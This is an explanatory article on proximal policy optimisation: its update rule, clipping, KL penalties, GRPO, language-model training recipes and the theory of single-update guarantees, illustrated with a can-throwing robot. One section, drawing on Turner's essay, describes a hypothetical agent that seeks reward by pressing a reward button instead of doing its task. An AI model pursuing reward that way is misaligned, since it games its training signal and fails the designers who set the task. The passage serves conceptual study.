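# Proximal policy optimisation: its update rule, what has been proved about it, and why it need not maximise reward

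## Reinforcement learning terms and three meanings of "maximise reward"

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for its actions, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later used PPO to train language models, and newer methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still use its clipping rule. PPO is usually described as maximising reward, but that can mean three quite different things, and some terms are needed to distinguish them.

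### A robot, a can and a bin

Suppose a robot is standing in a room, holding an empty can. The *state* is its situation: where it stands, where the bin is, and whether it still has the can. An *action* is one thing it can do next. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number that the training process assigns to an action or its outcome, here 1 when a can lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards.

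Suppose the robot has two actions at the start. It can throw the can, which goes in half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Or it can walk to the bin and drop the can in on the next step, which always works. Designers often make later rewards count for less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, walking brings a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and throwing brings 0.5 on average.

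The discount can change which policy is best. If throws went in 92 times out of 100, throwing would have the higher discounted return (0.92 against 0.9), although walking would put more cans in the bin. For this reason, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) treat the discount as an approximation in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They aim to maximise the undiscounted total, and they set γ below 1 because this makes the estimates less noisy, though it adds some systematic error.

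The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state if the robot goes on following its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the robot walks with probability 0.6 and throws with probability 0.4, the starting state has a value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Walking then has an advantage of +0.16, and throwing has an advantage of −0.24. An advantage is relative to the policy's own average, so it changes when the policy changes.

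In practice, the training process must estimate these numbers from a record of which cans went in and which missed. It usually trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the values from the observed returns.

In *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode is one complete response. A learned scoring model or a program that checks the answer usually gives a single reward at the end. The discount factor is typically 1, so rewards are not discounted.

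### The policy gradient

The adjustable numbers in a policy network are called its parameters, θ. J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with those parameters. The gradient of J points in the direction in which a small change to θ increases J fastest. *Policy gradient* methods estimate this gradient and take a step along it.

The obstacle is that the return depends on the environment (how the can flies, where the bin stands), for which the training process may have no equations. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial introduction to policy optimisation, derives the standard way round it. The probability of a whole episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ, so the environment's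 terms vanish on differentiation. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p then turns the gradient into an average over episodes, which sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes the action more likely. The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with negative advantage, weighting each action by the size of its advantage.

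Suppose the robot walks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. At p = 0.6, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.4 for walking and −0.6 for throwing. The average of this gradient times the advantage is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × (−0.24) = 0.096. This is positive, so θ should increase, which makes the robot walk more often.

Using the raw returns 0.9 and 0.5 instead of the advantages also gives 0.096. Subtracting the state's value changes the individual samples but never their average, because probabilities sum to one and an equal push on every action cancels out. With raw returns, a throw that misses scores 0 and leaves the policy unchanged, while a throw that lands makes throwing more likely. With the value subtracted, a miss counts as −0.74 and a hit as only +0.26, so updates from single episodes are less misleading.

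*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind. After each episode, REINFORCE changes every parameter by the product of a learning rate, the return minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability of the actions the policy took. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward.

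Williams also describes a two-action case, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, in which the average movement is always towards the better action, but there is always some chance that the process settles for good on the worse one. The robot example without its discount is such a case. A lucky run of early throws makes throwing more likely, misses leave the probabilities unchanged, and walking becomes too rare to recover. Williams compares this to a random walk between two traps, which can end in one even if it drifts towards the other.

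### Why data goes stale

The policy gradient is an average over what the *current* policy does. Suppose one large update raises the robot's probability of walking from 0.6 to 0.9. The stored episodes came from the old policy, so the robot still throws in four out of ten of them. Their advantages are also out of date. The starting state is now worth 0.86, so walking is only 0.04 better than average, but a second update on the old batch would still use an advantage of 0.16. This does no harm here because walking really is better. But if an action looked good only because of a few lucky samples, repeated updates on those samples can make the policy almost certain to choose it.

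OpenAI says that after one step, the quantity the program is minimising has "no more connection to performance", and that lowering it further on the same batch will usually ruin the policy. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested a version that corrected old samples for the change in probabilities but did not limit how far the policy could move. It averaged −0.39 across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Its score on one task, a running half-cheetah, was low enough to make the average negative.

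Staleness now matters in practice for language models because generating responses is slow and many training systems keep updating the model while it generates. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with GRPO. Training was stable with fresh data, but when the data was 8, 16 and 32 updates old, it collapsed at around step 220, 150 and 130 respectively and did not recover.

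Short lags seem to have milder effects. *DORA* (2026), a study of one such training system, found that responses one update old had a pass rate of 55.6%, against 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Old responses came more often from hard problems, which need long responses that are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. This comparison measures the quality of old responses but doesn't show the effect of training on them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing older data into training slows early learning.

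### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If data are reliable only near the policy that produced them, "near" needs a measure. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for two sets of action probabilities P and Q is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Take P as the old robot policy (walk 0.6, throw 0.4) and Q as the new one (0.9, 0.1). With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. A smaller update to (0.65, 0.35) gives about 0.005. If the new policy never throws, the divergence is infinite. Swapping P and Q changes the first result from 0.31 to 0.23. The first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plot, on a simulated hopping robot, produced a divergence of about 0.02.

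Training a language model often involves two such comparisons, and Lambert warns against confusing them. One is with the *old policy*, which collected the current batch and changes every batch or so. The other is with the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy keeps the model from drifting too far from it over the whole run.

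### Where training can stop

Gradient ascent stops at a *stationary point*, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. The return there may be anything from the best possible to the worst.

In a different task, the robot throws from a fixed spot, its throws scatter by a few degrees, and its policy has one adjustable number, the direction of aim. Hitting a small basket on the left gives a reward of 1, and hitting a large bin on the right gives 3. Aiming at the middle of the bin is the *global optimum*, meaning that no other available policy has a higher expected return. Aiming at the basket is a *local optimum*, because turning slightly either way lowers the expected return. The gradient is zero there, so following it does not turn the robot towards the bin. The gradient is also zero when the robot faces the far wall, because it gets no reward there and a slight turn doesn't change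 that.

"Available" is part of the definition. A robot whose arm cannot swing round to the bin has its global optimum at the basket.

These traps do not exist under some conditions. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that every stationary point is a global optimum if, among other conditions, the available policies include an optimal one and the problem of improving a single step of behaviour has no bad stationary points. The throwing robot meets the first of these conditions because it can aim at the bin. The theorem still does not cover it, because the basket and the wall create a bad stationary point in its single decision.

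The critic can cause a separate failure by biasing the gradient estimate. Schulman and colleagues point out in their paper on advantage estimation that more data reduces the noise in this estimate but not the bias. An algorithm that follows biased estimates may never converge, or may converge to a point that is not even a local optimum.

### Three questions in one phrase

"PPO maximises reward" runs together three questions:

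1. What quantity is the algorithm designed to increase?
2. Does training reach the highest return that any available policy could get?
3. Does the trained policy act for the sake of reward?

An algorithm's definition determines what it is designed to increase. REINFORCE follows an estimate of the gradient of expected return. PPO instead increases a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the return that is computed from the old policy's data and clipped to remove the incentive for large policy changes. OpenAI calls it "slightly inaccurate" to class PPO as a policy gradient algorithm. The surrogate is still meant to raise the return, so PPO is designed to increase reward in that loose sense.

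This doesn't determine where training ends up. Even if the algorithm works as designed at every step, a robot that starts out facing left may learn to hit the basket every time and keep doing so, for a return of 1 when 3 was possible.

The return a policy earns in training may not reveal what the trained policy aims for. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In one of Turner's examples, which is close to the robot, a person presses a button that delivers the reward each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot learns to bin every can. Each binned can comes with a press, so a robot that aims to bin cans and a robot that aims for presses earn the same return. They can be told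 apart by breaking the link between cans and presses, for example by leaving the button within reach and announcing that binned cans no longer earn reward. A robot that walks past the button and still bins the can is not a reward optimiser, even though it earned the highest return in training. Turner argues that methods like PPO will not in general produce reward optimisers. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disputes this for a broad range of algorithms.

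A robot can also act for the sake of reward and collect very little of it, for example if it lunges at the button whenever it sees it but usually misses. And if the button was within reach during training, the policy with the highest return was one that pressed it all day and left the cans on the floor. A robot that tidied the room, as its designers wanted, would then fall short of the global optimum.

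## How one PPO update works

In each iteration of PPO, the current policy acts for a while to collect a batch of data, and the training process estimates which actions turned out better than average. It then updates the policy several times on that batch before discarding the data. A plain policy gradient method takes only one step per batch, so PPO can collect much less data. Its clipping rule is meant to reduce the risk that the extra steps make the policy worse.

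### One iteration in order

The algorithm in the PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues fits in a few lines. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, fill in the bookkeeping. Put together, one iteration goes like this:

1. Copy the current policy. The copy is the old policy, and its probabilities stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
2. Run the old policy, usually in N environments at once for T steps each. Record the states, actions and rewards, the probability of each action, and the critic's estimate of each state's value.
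3. Estimate the advantage of every recorded action, using the critic's recorded estimates.
4. Set a target for the critic at each state: the recorded value plus the advantage estimate.
5. Split the N × T records into minibatches. On each one, take a gradient step that raises the clipped objective and another that moves the critic towards its targets. Go through the whole batch K times.
6. Discard the batch and return to step 1.

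PPO computes the advantages before fitting the critic to the new data. Schulman and colleagues warn in their paper on advantage estimation that fitting the critic first adds bias. In the extreme case, the critic memorises the batch and predicts every outcome in it. Every action then looks exactly as good as expected, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

### Estimating the advantages

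The usual method for step 3 is *generalised advantage estimation*. It starts from the critic's error at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is positive when a step went better than the critic expected. The advantage estimate adds up the errors from that step onwards, with later errors counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

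The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the current step's error, which uses the critic's value for the next state in place of all later rewards. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the observed return minus V(s_t), and the critic serves only as a baseline.

Suppose the robot walks to the bin and drops the can in, with γ = 0.9. The critic's estimate for the starting state is 0.7, close to the true value of 0.74. Its estimate for standing at the bin is 0.5, but the true value is 1. The error for walking is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.25, and the error for dropping the can is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A throw ends the episode at once, so its advantage estimate averages 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for any λ.

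With λ = 0, walking's estimated advantage is −0.25, which is lower than throwing's, so the update wrongly favours throwing. With λ = 1, the estimate for walking is −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.20. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.18, and the true advantage is 0.16.

A high λ makes the advantage estimates noisy. In an episode of a thousand steps, one lucky event near the end raises the estimate for every action before it, including the bad ones. A lower λ makes each estimate depend less on luck many steps later, but more on the critic's errors. A λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong, whereas a discount γ below 1 adds some even if the critic is perfect.

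Intermediate values of λ work best in practice. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 on a pole-balancing task, and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a simulated walking biped. They found λ = 0 too biased to perform well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

### The clipped objective

After the first gradient step on a batch, the policy in training is no longer the policy that collected the data. PPO corrects for this with the *probability ratio*, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one:

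$$r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

(Without the θ, r_t is still the reward.) If the robot's probability of walking rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and its probability of throwing falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a recorded walk has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a recorded throw has a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Weighted by these ratios, walks make up 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 of the batch and throws make up 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, as if the new policy had collected it. The unclipped surrogate objective is the average of ratio times advantage. The ratios correct the mix of actions in each state but not the mix of states, so the objective leaves out rooms that the new policy would enter but the old one never did.

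Nothing in that average discourages large changes. An action with a positive advantage raises the surrogate for as long as its probability rises. PPO therefore compares each term with a clipped version and keeps the smaller one:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value that did best in the 2017 tests, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it the two terms are equal and clipping changes nothing. Outside it there are four cases, shown here for advantages of +1 and −1:

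| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the ratio |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

A sample stops contributing when its action has a positive advantage and has become more than 20% more likely, or has a negative advantage and has become more than 20% less likely. In both cases, the policy has moved past the edge of the interval in the favoured direction.

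When the policy has moved the wrong way on a sample, that sample still has a gradient that pushes the policy back. The policy can move the wrong way because all the samples share one network. If the robot learns to throw more often in one room, it may also throw more often in a similar room where throwing was a bad idea. A throw recorded there could have a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of −1, and its gradient makes throwing less likely again. If PPO used the clipped term alone, the sample would contribute a constant −1.2 with a gradient of zero, so it would not help correct the mistake.

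At the start of an iteration every ratio is 1, so the gradient of the clipped objective equals the ordinary policy gradient estimate. The first step on each batch is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step, and PPO differs only from the second step onward.

The clipped objective can never exceed the unclipped surrogate, because PPO keeps the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms for each sample. But the surrogate only estimates how well the new policy would do, so the clipped objective can still overestimate the policy's performance. In their introduction, Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a lower bound on that performance, which is a stronger claim than their derivation supports.

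### Why clipping does not bound the ratio

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* states that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval. A sample whose gradient is zero no longer contributes to the update, but the policy can still move further from the version that generated the data. Some descriptions therefore overstate what clipping does. Lambert, for example, writes in one passage that PPO "bounds how far the policy can drift" from that version.

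The robot has a single parameter θ, a 0.6 probability of walking, and one recorded walk with an advantage of +1. The first gradient is 0.4. With a learning rate of 5 (far too high, but it makes the effect easy to see), θ rises by 2, the probability of walking jumps to 0.92, and the ratio goes from 1 to 1.53. The clip has no effect on this step because the ratio is still 1 when the program computes the gradient. On the next step the ratio is above the clip limit of 1.2, so the gradient is zero and the ratio stays at 1.53 instead of moving back towards 1.2.

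An update based on one sample can also push another sample's ratio past the clipping limit, or further past it. Suppose walking has a ratio of 1.25 in one room, where the gradient is now zero, and 1.05 in a similar room, where the gradient is still nonzero. Raising the probability of walking in the second room will probably raise it in the first as well. PPO also usually uses the Adam optimiser, which includes part of earlier gradients in each step, so the parameters can keep moving in a direction after the gradient in that direction has become zero.

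Training software often logs a "clip fraction", the share of samples whose ratio lies outside the interval. Lambert points out that this overcounts the samples that have stopped contributing to the gradient, because it includes those whose gradient still pulls the ratio back. It also doesn't measure how far outside the interval the ratios are. In practice, keeping the new policy near the old one depends heavily on a small learning rate and a limited number of passes over the batch.

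### The version with a KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO without clipping, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Unlike a clipped sample, this penalty pulls the policy back, and the pull gets stronger the further the policy has moved. But β is difficult to choose, because a value that suits one task may be wrong for another, or for a later stage of the same task. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), avoids choosing β by setting a hard limit on the divergence, but this makes the mathematics of each update more complicated.

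The adaptive version of PPO adjusts the penalty coefficient β after each policy update to keep the divergence near a target chosen by the designer. If the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, the program doubles β, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, the program halves β. With a target of 0.01, for example, β doubles for the next update if the divergence is above 0.015 and halves if it is below about 0.0067. Because β changes only after an update, some updates still overshoot the target, though Schulman and colleagues found this was rare.

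### The critic's loss and the entropy bonus

Many implementations use one network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the critic. Since a change to the shared layers affects both, the program has to train them together, on a combined objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

The middle term is the critic's squared error, and c₁ and c₂ are weights the designer chooses. Some implementations also clip the change in the critic's estimate, but Shen and colleagues describe this as an optional detail that many leave out.

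The last term, S, is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over actions. A robot that walks with probability 0.6 and throws with probability 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. If those probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. Adding entropy to the objective discourages the policy from settling on one action before it has tried the others enough.

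The entropy bonus also changes what PPO is designed to increase. The robot gets the highest return by always walking, but a policy that always walks has zero entropy. With a fixed c₂ above zero, the combined objective is highest at a policy that still throws occasionally. Designers accept this because the bonus encourages exploration, though some omit it, as Schulman and colleagues did in their robot tests.

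### What the 2017 tests found

The PPO paper compared these versions on seven simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and reaching. Each version ran three times on each task, for a million steps per run. The scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result on each task:

| Version | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
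| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |

Limiting the update clearly helped, but the evidence that clipping is better than a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best version with a penalty, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12, so the choice of setting mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Three runs per task is also a small sample for judging a difference of 0.08.

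With ε = 0.2, PPO outperformed five other methods, including TRPO, on almost all of the seven tasks. It also trained a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets and to get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other actor-critic methods, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games and counted how many games each method won. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C 1. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C 1, with one tie. PPO tended to learn faster, but ACER more often finished with the higher score. They also report that PPO needed more game experience than the older DQN but much less computing time.

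These experiments did not measure how close PPO came to the highest possible return. A score of 1 on the robot tasks is the best result any tested run achieved.

### PPO for language models

Shen and colleagues list four networks in the standard setup for language models, where each token is an action. The policy generates the response. The critic predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. A frozen reward model scores the finished response, and a frozen reference policy gives the probability each token had before reinforcement learning.

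PPO needs a reward for every token, but the reward model gives one score, R, for the whole response. The usual solution is to add that score at the last token and to charge every token, including the last, for departing from the reference policy:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{before it} \end{cases}$$

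Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. Suppose a three-token response scores 2, β is 0.1, and the policy gives the first and third tokens the same probabilities as the reference does. The policy gives the second token a probability of 0.6, and the reference gives it 0.4. The second token's reward is −0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) = −0.04, so the three rewards are 0, −0.04 and 2. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does gets a small positive reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. The program computes these rewards once, when it collects the batch, and keeps them fixed through all K passes.

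PPO then uses the critic's predictions to assign credit to individual tokens. Suppose the critic predicts a final score of 0.4 just before the model writes a line of a proof and 0.7 just after. Ignoring the KL penalty, the errors over that line add up to +0.3, and generalised advantage estimation gives most of that credit to the tokens in the line and some of it to the tokens before. This works only as well as the critic can predict final scores from half-finished answers.

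This version of PPO is designed to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for drift, and the policy that maximises this quantity is generally not the one with the highest score.

### GRPO: a group instead of a critic

The critic is often as large as the language model it assists, and it has to learn to value every token from a score that arrives only at the end. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with it. For each question, the old policy writes a group of G responses. A reward model or a checking program scores them, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

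$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in response i gets this advantage. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only one answer is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of the correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of the others gets −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

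GRPO uses the same probability ratio and clip as PPO. It also keeps a KL penalty towards the reference policy, but subtracts it directly from the objective instead of including it in the rewards. The penalty for each token is β(u − log u − 1), where u is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now drop the KL penalty.

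*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, estimates that this saves close to half of a run's memory. Credit is coarser, though, because every token in a correct answer gets the same positive advantage, even the tokens in a pointless detour. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, so that each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it.

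Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO increases. Suppose answers are marked right or wrong, the group is large, and there is no KL penalty, and let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The plain policy gradient for that question follows the gradient of p. GRPO multiplies it by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small gain on a question the model nearly always fails counts about five times as much as the same gain on one it gets right half the time. In effect, GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p (setting aside a further adjustment for response length). Both averages are highest when the model answers everything correctly, but a model that can't do this may trade some questions off against others differently from one trained on the average of p.

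Lambert reports that some researchers remove the division for this reason, but points out that questions with very few correct answers may be the ones worth learning from.

The adjustment for length introduces another imbalance. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. In Lambert's code example, each token of a four-token response gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token of a seven-token response gets 0.14.

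### When the clip does nothing

*DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains are evidence for scoring responses against their group, but they are almost no evidence about clipping, because training made only one update after each round of sampling. Every ratio should therefore have been 1 when the gradient was computed, so clipping should have had no effect.

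According to Lambert, PPO and GRPO often take only one gradient step per batch when training language models, and the KL penalty is then the main restraint on the policy. But DAPO, an open recipe, takes 16 steps per batch. Another, Tülu 3, used four PPO passes for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

A software mismatch can also trigger the clip on the first step, before the policy has changed. Developers often generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same model. If the old probabilities come from the generating software, the ratios then won't start at exactly 1, and the clip may remove some samples' contribution to the gradient.

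### What published recipes use in 2026

Published recipes for open models now use GRPO more often than the original PPO. *GRPO++* (Wolfe) describes GRPO as the method behind most open-source reasoning models. DeepSeek used it for its V4 models, training a specialist model for each domain on example responses and then with GRPO, before merging the specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes training many specialists and merging them as the typical pattern of 2026 recipes. The typical recipe in 2022 and 2023 was a single sequence of training on example responses, training a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models publish less about their training, so it's less clear which update rule they use.

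In on-policy distillation, the merged model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. In its basic form, this stage has no reward to increase. GRPO raises the specialists' scores, and the final model learns the resulting behaviour by imitating them.

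## What is proved about a single update

PPO increases a surrogate objective that it computes from the old policy's data, but the designer wants a higher return. An exact formula links the two. This formula shows when an update must raise the return and what the surrogate leaves out.

### The performance difference lemma

Suppose a new policy replaces an old one. The *performance difference lemma* expresses the change in expected return through the old policy's advantages:

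$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The average runs over episodes that the new policy produces.

An action's advantage is the average of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the old policy's value function. The proof multiplies the term for step t by γ^t and adds up the terms over an episode. Step 0 contributes +γV(s₁) and step 1 contributes −γV(s₁), which cancel. The same happens for every later state, which leaves the episode's return minus V(s₀). Over the new policy's episodes, the return averages J(π_new), and V(s₀) averages J(π_old) because both policies start from the same distribution of states. The sum therefore averages J(π_new) − J(π_old).

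We can check this on the robot with the can. If its probability of walking rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected advantage at the start is 0.9 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.12. At the bin it has only one action, whose advantage is zero. The return should therefore rise by 0.12, from 0.74 to 0.86, and it does.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both credit the lemma to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The lemma implies that the return cannot fall if the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state. Choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state meets this condition, and repeating that step is the classical method of policy iteration. With a neural network and estimated advantages, though, the expected advantage will almost always be negative in some states. Whether the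 return rises then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

### What the surrogate leaves out

Grouping the lemma's sum by state makes this dependence explicit:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here ρ_new(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. The training process has no data on these visits, because the new policy has not acted yet. The surrogate, L, uses the old policy's visits instead:

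$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

This is PPO's unclipped surrogate, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The surrogate corrects for the change in action probabilities under the new policy, but not for the change in how often each state is visited.

At the old policy, L and J have the same value and the same gradient. A small enough step that raises L therefore raises J, but this doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

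### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford answered that question for one kind of update. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, first finds the policy π′ that maximises the surrogate and then moves only a fraction α of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

In the slightly simplified form that the TRPO paper gives, their bound is

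$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where ξ is the largest absolute expected advantage of π′ in any state. The surrogate's gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty grows with α², so if the surrogate promises any gain at all, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

The step with the largest guaranteed gain is small. With γ = 0.99, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the surrogate's gain is at most 100αξ, while the penalty is 19,800α²ξ. Even if the surrogate's gain reaches that maximum, the guaranteed gain is largest at α ≈ 0.0025, which moves the policy 0.25% of the way to π′.

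Mixing is also awkward for neural networks. The mixture of two networks is usually not a network of the same kind, so the program would have to store both and choose between them at random, and each update would add another network. Schulman and colleagues call mixture policies "unwieldy and restrictive in practice".

### The TRPO bound

The TRPO paper extends the guarantee to any pair of policies. It measures the distance between them with the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. When the robot's action probabilities change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), the total variation is 0.3.

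In the proof, both policies start from the same state and use the same random numbers. If the total variation distance between them is at most α in every state, the random numbers can be arranged so that the policies choose different actions with probability at most α at each step. The policies stay in the same state until their first disagreement. The surrogate correctly includes the effect of that disagreement but omits the effect of later ones, in states that the old policy would not have reached. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, so it shrinks with α². The errors over all steps add up to at most 4γ·max|A|·α²/(1 − γ)².

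The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so the same bound holds in terms of KL:

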